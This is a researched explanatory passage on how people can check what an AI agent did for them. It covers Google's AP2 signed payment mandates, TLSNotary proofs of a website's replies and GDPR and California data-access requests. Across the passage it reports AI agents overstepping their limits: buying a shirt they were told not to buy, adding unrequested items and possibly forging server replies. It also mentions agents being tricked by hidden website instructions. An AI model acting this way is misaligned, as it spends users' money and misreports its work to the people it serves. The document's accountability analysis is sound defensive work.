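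An automated judge would help Anna more by applying "cannot tell" to each part of the report separately, as Sun and colleagues' verifier does, than by giving it as the whole answer. For the gutter enquiry, it could report that the form contained the right phone number and the website showed its confirmation page, but that it is unclear whether the roofer has the message. Anna would then know that the agent had probably done its part and that she only needs to ask the roofer whether the enquiry arrived.

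## Signed payment records and proofs of a server's reply

A recording of an agent's session may not convince a shop or a bank, because whoever holds it can edit it. A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

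Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures to record what a buyer authorised and what the shop and the payment companies accepted. It works only if those companies support it. TLSNotary, an open-source project, lets a browser prove what a website sent, and the website doesn't have to support it.

### A purchase under AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it added support for purchases made while the buyer is away and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls the signed authorisations "mandates". A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment.

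AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of gold sneakers. Suppose Anna wants to buy this pair from a particular shop for at most $200 and expects to be busy when they go on sale.

1. The agent turns her request into two "open" mandates, which set limits for a later order. One allows a single pair of the sneakers from this shop, and the other allows a payment to it of up to $200. In the sample data, both expire after an hour.
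2. A screen that runs without a language model shows Anna these limits. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs the resulting checkout, which lists the sneakers at $199 with standard shipping and 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates with its own key, one accepting this checkout and one authorising $199 from a particular card. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
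5. Anna's wallet provider compares the payment mandates with each other and releases a payment token.
6. The shop does the same with the checkout mandates and requests the payment.
7. The payment processor checks the payment mandates and signs a Payment Receipt. The shop signs a Checkout Receipt, which contains an order number.

If Anna is present, she can skip the open mandates and approve the final checkout herself.

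| Signed statement | Who signs it | Who can have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Anna, or the agent's vendor for her | The agent and the shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Anna, or the agent's vendor for her | The agent, the wallet provider and the payment companies |
| Checkout with items and price | The shop | The agent and the shop |
| Closed mandates | The agent, or Anna if she is present | The same parties as for the open ones |
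| Checkout Receipt | The shop | The agent and the shop |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | The agent, the wallet provider and the payment companies |

The agent's software stores the mandates with their receipts, and the wallet provider stores the Payment Receipt. The specification sets no minimum time for keeping these records and doesn't require anyone to give the buyer a copy. It describes an automatic way to retrieve Checkout Mandates as something that would be very useful, but leaves the details for later. Anna's access to the records therefore depends on the agent's vendor, the shop and the wallet provider.

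A receipt signed by the shop would be useful to Anna even if she got it from the agent, because the agent could not forge one without the shop's secret key. The agent could still withhold the receipt. Anna's software would need the shop's public key to check the signature. The receipt would also give her the order number that a guest lookup page requires.

#### What the checks catch

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent websites from tricking it with hidden instructions. It requires ordinary code, without a language model, to check every mandate.

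These checks would stop some of the unrequested extras that agents add. The item rule requires the cart to contain the approved quantities and nothing more. If the agent added a $7.99 warranty as a separate item, the shop would have to reject the order, even if the total stayed below $200.

AP2 defines no limits on the delivery address or the email address, although developers can add new kinds of limit. An agent could therefore stay within its mandate and still send the sneakers to the wrong flat.

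AP2 also limits duplicate orders. An agent that has used an open mandate must not use it for another order until it receives a receipt rejecting the first order. If the connection drops and no receipt arrives, the agent can't use the mandate to buy the sneakers again. Anna might end up without them, but she is less likely to pay for two pairs.

The receipts show that the shop accepted the order and the processor accepted the payment, but not that the sneakers arrived. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats AP2's records as evidence of the transaction only, and defines a separate, experimental statement for what the provider delivered.

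### Who pays for an unapproved purchase

Aashis Luitel's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August 2026) discusses a different kind of failure. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's vendor has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the user's task.

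According to the article, AP2 provides records that can show what each participant saw. Its headline calls this "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve, because the protocol does not decide who bears the loss.

Google doesn't appear to have replied to the article directly. According to the FAQ in AP2's documentation, the protocol is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable, which is a more modest claim than the one criticized in the article's headline. In a dispute, a card network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the buyer's complaint. The specification leaves the dispute procedure to others.

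AP2 offers some protection if a user asks an agent only to search for a shirt and the agent tries to buy it. A shop that follows AP2 must receive a valid Checkout Mandate before it completes a purchase, and the user would not have signed one, so the order should fail. But the agent could still buy the shirt with a saved card through an ordinary checkout, which doesn't require a mandate.

The evidence is also weaker if the vendor signs for the user. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that a mandate can carry a signature from the user's own credential or from a key that a trusted agent vendor holds. A signature from the vendor's key shows that the vendor vouches for the user's consent. If Anna says that she never saw the approval screen, the vendor's signature can't show whether she did.

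When the buyer did approve something, the dispute is often about how much freedom that approval gave the agent. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says a threshold question is whether the agent acted within the authority the consumer granted. An instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday implies some discretion. A mandate can record a price limit and a list of acceptable products, but not everything a sensible person would take into account. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) similarly distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge.

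A signed record can also be used against the buyer. Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for, had apparently checked out the cart himself. If he had approved the same cart through AP2, the shop could have shown a signed statement that he accepted four cartons, though the statement would not have recorded why the agent added them.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. AP2 would give the payment companies a Payment Mandate with the amount and the payee. To protect the buyer's privacy, the list of items normally goes only to the shop, so someone has to bring the two mandates together in a dispute. The hash of the checkout shows that they belong to the same purchase.

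Mastercard and Google are working on another standard, Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. This comes closer to providing the link that Luitel finds missing, though a card network or a court would still have to decide who pays.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's instruction through the systems of all the companies involved.

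### How widely shops use AP2

McConnon's *AI shops, so you don't drop* reports that more than 60 technology and payments companies backed AP2 at its launch. But AP2 is an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which only 26 sites had adopted by September, according to Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026). That number has probably risen since, because Shopify's Shop MCP, released in October, builds on UCP. However, a shop can use UCP without accepting mandates.

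Google's own products may use AP2 more. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini can pay for US users with Visa and Mastercard tokens, which stand in for the card number. Newsroom America lists AP2 as a topic of the launch in November, but this doesn't show that each purchase carries signed mandates. Google doesn't appear to have published how many purchases do.

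People who buy through Gemini get an ordinary record of their purchases on a new Google Wallet page called Agents, according to *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026). Like the order tab for Amazon's Buy for Me, this list comes from the company whose agent placed the orders.

AP2 also has competitors. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so a buyer may get different records from different shops.

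If a service recognizes the protocol but doesn't accept mandates, it can return the error "mandates_not_supported", and the agent can then use a normal checkout. A shop that doesn't use AP2 at all shows its checkout page. In both cases, Anna has the confirmation email and her card statement, but no signed record of the limits she set. The same is true when a computer-use agent clicks through a guest checkout, even if the shop supports AP2 for other agents.

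AP2 covers only payments. Its designers suggest that mandates could one day authorise other actions, but for now an enquiry to a roofer or a vote for a baby otter leaves no signed mandate.

### Why a saved reply convinces nobody else

Browsers and websites normally communicate through TLS, the encryption protocol used for addresses that begin with "https". At the start of a session, the server proves its identity, and both sides agree on secret keys. Each piece of data then carries an authentication code that the sender computed with one of these keys.

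Suppose a shop replies "Order 80215 confirmed" with a valid authentication code. The browser can verify that the reply came from the server, because only the server and the browser itself could have computed the code. An outsider who sees the same data can't tell which of the two wrote the reply. According to TLSNotary, the browser's side has the key that the server uses and can easily produce a fake transcript.

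#### Adding a second party

TLSNotary prevents this by splitting the browser's keys between the browser and a second party, the verifier. The two run the connection together using secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result from their secret inputs without revealing those inputs to each other.

1. The browser and the verifier jointly connect to the shop and send the request. The verifier sees only encrypted data, and to the shop this looks like a normal connection.
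2. The shop replies. Because the verifier still withholds its part of the keys, the browser can't compute a valid code for a reply of its own.
3. The browser commits to the data it has received, which means that it can't exchange the data for something else later.
4. The browser reads the reply and chooses which parts to disclose. The verifier checks them against the commitment.

The person who needs convincing can act as the verifier. If Anna's agent runs on its vendor's computer, her phone could in principle check what the shop sent to the vendor's browser, so she would not have to trust the vendor's screenshots.

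If the proof has to convince someone who wasn't there, a notary can take the verifier's place. According to TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*, the notary typically signs a transcript that contains commitments to all the requests and replies. Anna could show this transcript to her bank months later, but the bank would have to trust the notary.

The transcript covers what the browser sent as well as what it received. For the gutter enquiry, it could prove which phone number the agent entered and whether it filled in the honeypot field.

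#### What the user can hide

Anna can reveal the order number and the total while hiding her address, her card details and the cookies that keep her signed in. Some related systems can also prove a fact about a hidden value. *TrustedARI* (2026) gives the example of proving that someone is over 18 without disclosing their age.

Redaction can also mislead. If Anna showed her bank the line "Order 80215" and hid the word "cancelled" next to it, every visible character would be authentic. The bank should therefore insist on seeing the order's status as well as its number.

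#### What a proof costs

Multi-party computation requires sending far more data than ordinary encryption. TLSNotary's developers estimated that, with an upgrade planned for 2025, the browser would have to upload about 25 megabytes per session, plus about 10 megabytes for each kilobyte it sends and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte it receives.

For a 2-kilobyte order request and a 100-kilobyte reply, the upload is 25 + 20 + 4 = 49 megabytes, which takes about 20 seconds at an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. This would be acceptable for one important order. But if the agent attached a 1-megabyte photo of the gutter to an enquiry, the photo alone would add about 10 gigabytes.

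An agent therefore can't use the method for everything it does. It would have to know in advance which of a session's many requests mattered, because nobody can turn an ordinary recording into a proof afterwards. Proving what a page shows later, such as an order's status, is easier because the browser can load the page again with a verifier.

TLSNotary is also still in development. In a 2026 roadmap, PSE, the research group behind it, planned to release the first production-ready version in the second half of the year. The roadmap listed full support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the encryption protocol, as paused. PSE was also reviewing a simpler mode that has less delay but requires more trust.

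### What the proof establishes

A valid proof shows that a particular server sent particular bytes in reply to a particular request. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, warns that if the server supplies false data, the transcript is "technically valid but semantically wrong".

If the roofer's website silently discards Anna's gutter enquiry, she can still obtain a valid proof of its confirmation page. The proof would help her show that she tried to contact the roofer, for instance if they later disagree about a deadline. It would not show that the roofer has read the message, just as proof of an "Order confirmed" page doesn't show that a shop has sent the goods.

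The proof also depends on who ran the second half of the connection. IPTF notes that a notary who colludes with the user can certify false content. If Anna used a friend as the notary in her dispute with a shop, the shop could reasonably doubt the proof.

#### Proofs for AI agents

*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies notarised sessions to agents, under the name "Web Proofs". The server can be a website or the remote service that runs the agent's language model. In the second case, the agent's operator could prove what the model's input and output were.

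Such a proof might have helped Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer, who had no access to the operator's private instructions. If the operator had notarised the agent's sessions with its model, they could have disclosed the prompt that led to the article and proved that it was genuine. Shambaugh still couldn't have ruled out that the order came in an earlier session the operator withheld, because notarising one session doesn't prove that there were no others.

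*Binding Agent ID* (2025) includes proofs of servers' replies in a scheme for holding agents accountable. As the paper describes it, the agent records the whole TLS session and then proves that certain data appeared in the reply, without revealing the rest. But the agent also has the session keys, so unless another part of the design keeps it from using them, it could forge a reply and prove that the forgery contains the data.

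*TrustedARI* considers agents whose requests pass through an intermediary. It concludes that using a notary to prove an entire request and reply would add too much overhead to be practical in this setting, and points to designs where the intermediary relays the encrypted traffic and checks it on the way. *TessPay* (2026) proposes a "verify-then-pay" system for purchases by agents. For a physical product, a proof of the shop's reply would trigger the payment too early, since the shop can confirm an order long before it packs the parcel.

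## Using data-protection law to obtain the service's record

Signed mandates and notarised sessions help only if someone arranged them before the agent acted, but data-protection law can help afterwards. It lets Anna ask a shop or a roofer for the personal data they hold about her, even if she has no account with them. The answer comes from their own records rather than from her agent.

### What Article 15 requires

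Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right of access to their personal data. The regulation applies to a one-person roofing firm as well as to a large retailer. It doesn't cover what private people do for purely personal purposes, so a neighbour who sells an old keyboard probably doesn't have to answer an access request.

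The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The Right of Access* lists what a person can get from an organisation: confirmation of whether it is processing data about them, a copy of the data, and further information such as the purposes and the recipients.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. According to the EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a summary of its guidance, people should receive the actual data, not just a summary of it. The organisation must reply within one month. It can take another two months if the request is complex, but must say so within the first month. The first copy is free, and people can make the request in any format without giving a reason.

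For the kettle order, the copy should include the email address, delivery address and items the agent entered at checkout. It should also include later entries about Anna, such as a note that the shop cancelled her order because the kettle was out of stock. A guest lookup page may show less than this.

An organisation that holds no data about the user must tell her so. That reply is weaker evidence than a copy of an order, because the organisation may have searched under the wrong email address.

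The right of access can also help uncover actions that nobody asked for. If a window company Anna has never heard of starts emailing her, she can ask where it got her address. An answer such as "the form on our website, on 3 November at 14:05" would suggest that her agent had contacted the company. She can only do this if she knows which company to ask.

A contact form message may be deleted before the roofer has to reply to a request for it. If the roofer uses Formspree's free plan, an enquiry sent on 3 November stays in the history only until 3 December. If Anna asks on 20 November, the roofer has until 20 December to reply. The reply should cover what the roofer held when the request arrived, and the roofer must not delete the enquiry to avoid disclosing it. But a roofer who first looks for it on 18 December may find nothing, so Anna should ask early and mention the date of the enquiry.

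### Showing that a record is yours

To answer a request, an organisation has to find the right data and confirm that the requester is the person the data are about. The EDPB calls these steps identification and authentication. Logging in to an account is usually enough for both, and some sites then offer a download button, which guests can't use.

A service can't refuse an access request on the ground that the person has no account. The EDPB gives the example of a local bookshop that keeps the names and addresses of customers who ordered home delivery. If one of them asks for access in person, the shop can print out their data and add the required information about how it uses the data.

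Under Article 12, an organisation with reasonable doubts about someone's identity can ask for more information, but only as much as it needs to confirm who they are. A shop that has the email address from a guest order can often send a code there. A copy of an identity card may prove less, since the shop can check only the name and perhaps the address against the order.

Under Article 11, an organisation that has no need to identify people doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. If it can show that it is unable to identify the person, the right of access doesn't apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses that the organisation should first tell the person clearly that it can't identify them and consider any extra details they offer.

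Sometimes no extra details from the requester would prove that the data is theirs. *Comments on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (Cormack, 2022) gives the example of someone asking a website to "give me all data relating to 'my' IP address". The requester could be an abusive partner on the same home broadband, or a fraudster interested in whoever had the address before. Even proof that the requester uses the address today would not show who used it last month.

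### California's matching standards

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a similar "right to know". It applies only to for-profit businesses that meet thresholds such as annual revenue above about $26.6 million or large-scale trade in personal data, so most local roofers and small online shops fall outside it. A business normally has 45 days to answer and can extend this once by another 45 days.

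The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since 1 January, set two standards for people who have no password-protected account or can't get into theirs.

| What the person asks for | Required certainty | One way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of data, such as "purchase history" | Reasonable | At least two details that match the business's records |
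| Specific pieces of data, such as one order | Reasonably high | At least three matching details and a signed declaration under penalty of perjury |

The business has to compare the person's details with the data it already holds before it asks for more, and it can't charge for the check. As an example of the lower standard, the regulations describe a retailer that asks a customer to name recently purchased items or the amount of the latest purchase. Anna needs the specific data to find out whether the agent ordered the right kettle, so she has to meet the higher standard.

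If the business can't verify the person, it must refuse to disclose specific pieces of data. If no reasonable method of verification exists, it has to say so and explain why.

The GDPR doesn't specify how many details must match, so each organisation has to judge what is proportionate. California's standards are easier to predict, but they can be harder to meet if the agent made mistakes, because Anna's correct details have to match what the agent typed.

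### Three requests under both regimes

| Request | Under the GDPR | Under California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Guest order with a known email address | Likely to succeed | Likely to succeed if the shop is large enough to be covered |
| Contact form message with a mistyped email address | Possible if other details match and a copy still exists | Possible at a large company, but most roofers are not covered |
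| Anonymous vote tied only to an IP address | Very unlikely to succeed | Very unlikely to succeed, and many zoos are not covered |

#### The guest order

Anna writes to the shop from the email address the agent entered at checkout. She gives the order number, the date and the $39.99 total, and asks for all the data about her, including any notes on the order. The shop can find the order by its number and reply to the address it already has, so someone who knows only Anna's name and home address would not receive the data.

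In California, she could offer her email address, the delivery address and the amount charged to her card as the three matching details, and sign the declaration. Her card statement is useful because the amount doesn't depend on the agent's report.

If the order went through a relay email address, as with Amazon's Buy for Me, Anna may not know which email address the shop has on file. She can still give the shop her name, her delivery address and the product she ordered. She doesn't need to make a request if the order page or confirmation email answers her question.

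#### The mistyped contact form

The agent entered "anna.meier" instead of "anna.maier" in the roofer's form. Anna asks the roofer for everything stored under her correct email address. The roofer searches for it, finds nothing and replies in good faith that they have no data about her.

She can improve her chances by adding her phone number, the date and a phrase from the message, and by mentioning that the email address may contain a typo. She should also ask the roofer to check the spam folder and any service that stores the form's submissions, since the roofer is responsible for data it holds on their behalf.

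The roofer shouldn't confirm Anna's identity by writing to the address on the form, because it may belong to someone actually named Anna Meier. Calling the phone number in the message would be safer. If the agent also got the number wrong, the roofer has to decide whether the remaining details are enough to identify her. An exact quotation from the message is better evidence than a name, but Anna can provide one only if the agent saved the text.

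If the roofer finds the enquiry, Anna can have the email address corrected. California requires a business to verify the person using data other than the data they want to correct, so a large roofing company could not turn her away just because her real email address doesn't match the wrong one.

If the website silently discarded the message, there is nothing to disclose, so Anna would get the same "no data" reply as after an incomplete search. For an ordinary quote, a phone call is quicker than a legal request and can answer the same question.

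#### The anonymous vote

The zoo's server log identifies the voter only by IP address, which the agent's vendor may use for many customers. Anna could ask the vendor for the address and the exact time, but another customer might have voted from the same address in the same minute.

The zoo doesn't need to know who voted, so it could rely on Article 11 after explaining why it can't identify Anna. Her chances would improve if the poll gave each voter a cookie with a unique code and stored that code with their vote. If the agent saved the cookie, Anna could send the zoo the code. But few agents are likely to keep a cookie for this purpose, and many polls don't store votes individually.

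California's regulations describe a similar problem with a mobile app that works without an account. The business can ask the person to show that they are the only consumer associated with the data, for instance by responding to a notification on their device. There is no comparable test for a shared IP address. The CCPA also generally doesn't cover public bodies or non-profits, and many zoos are one or the other.

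### How often organisations answer

In 2024, 30 data-protection authorities examined how organisations handle access requests. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025), 1,185 organisations answered the authorities' questionnaire, and about two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high. Larger organisations and those that received more requests tended to do better. Many reported very few requests in 2023, so the authorities suspected that some fail to recognise them. Anna might therefore write "access request under Article 15 GDPR" in the subject line, although the law doesn't require it.

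Organisations that fill in a regulator's questionnaire may describe their procedures more favourably than a customer would. In *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann tested companies' responses directly by sending requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the companies were unreachable or did not reply, and 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, but the success rate fell again by the last round.

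These figures are old, and companies may have improved since. But the researchers had user accounts with many of the apps, which should have made them easier to identify than a person who once filled in a contact form.

### Impostors and the cost of stricter checks

Some organisations give data to the wrong person. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr describe how Pavur, with Knerr's consent, requested her data in her name from about 150 organisations. Of the 83 that held data about her, 24% disclosed it without properly checking who was asking, and another 16% asked for identification that would have been easy to forge.

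In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (2019), Di Martino and colleagues tried to get other people's data from 55 organisations by impersonating those people, using only forged or publicly available information. Fifteen organisations gave them full access to the person's data, including financial transactions and location histories. For *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020), Bufalieri and colleagues sent requests to more than 300 organisations. Of those that handled the request, 50.4% had flaws in how they identified people or sent the data.

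Lauradoux and Santos (2022) told the EDPB in *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* that organisations used weak methods to verify requests, and that data-protection authorities gave differing advice and asked for unnecessary documents.

Stricter checks would have stopped many of these impostors, but they would also make it harder for guests to get their records, because a guest has few ways to prove a connection to an order. A name, home address and phone number are easy for others to find, so a careful shop should give them little weight. Access to the mailbox on the order is much better evidence, but Anna doesn't have it because her agent mistyped the address, so she looks like an impostor to the shop.

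A shop can ask for details that are hard to guess but easy for a real buyer to supply, such as the order number, the exact amount on the card statement or a code on the packing slip. This can keep out most strangers without requiring an identity card, but it is less effective against someone who lives with the buyer and opens the parcel.

As another safeguard, Cormack suggests sending a notice to the contact details on file, asking the person to object if they did not make the request. This works well for an ordinary guest order. But if the stored address is wrong, the notice bounces or goes to a stranger, so the shop shouldn't treat the lack of an objection as proof of identity.

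### Requests by and about AI agents

California's rules on verifying requests don't mention AI agents. They allow an "authorized agent" to act for a consumer, but the agent must be a person or a business entity, so a program can't be one. The company that runs the program might qualify if Anna gives it signed permission. The business that receives the request could still ask Anna to verify her identity or confirm the permission directly.

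According to the EDPB's summary, third parties, such as guardians acting for children, can make requests. The summary doesn't mention AI agents either, but nothing in it obviously prevents Anna from having an agent write the email for her. National law may require a company making the request on her behalf to prove its authority.

It is still better for Anna to send the request herself. If the agent receives and summarises the reply, she is again relying on the system she wanted to check. An agent that resends the request after every delay could also give the organisation grounds to refuse, because the GDPR lets organisations reject excessive, repetitive requests or charge for them. In California, an agent that signs the declaration for her would be making a statement under penalty of perjury in her name.

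Anna can also send an access request to the agent's vendor. She can easily prove who she is because she has an account there. Chats, screenshots and logs of the agent's actions can count as her personal data if the vendor has kept them in a form it can link to her. The request may get her more of the agent's log than the product displays. If she used the agent through her employer, she will probably have to ask the employer, because the vendor may hold the data only on the employer's behalf.

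### A proposed limit on requests made to gather evidence

People already use the right of access to find out what a company's systems did. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for data about how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of this data.

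The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that people don't have to give reasons for an access request, and that they are entitled to a free first copy of their data even if they want it for purposes unrelated to data protection. The case concerned a patient who wanted his dental records for a possible malpractice claim.

The European Commission wants to change this through its Digital Omnibus reform package. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, organisations could refuse a request or charge for it if the person is abusing GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. The firm also summarises an official opinion that supports a clearer rule but would link it to abusive intention. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that organisations could refuse, delay or charge for requests by claiming abuse.

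The change is not yet law. Member states agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, according to Turki.

If the Commission's version passed, a shop might argue that Anna wants evidence about her agent and isn't trying to protect her data. She would have a good answer if she suspected a mistyped email address, because checking whether data are accurate is one of the main purposes of the right of access. Her position would be weaker if she already knew the stored details were correct and wanted the record only for a dispute with the agent's vendor.
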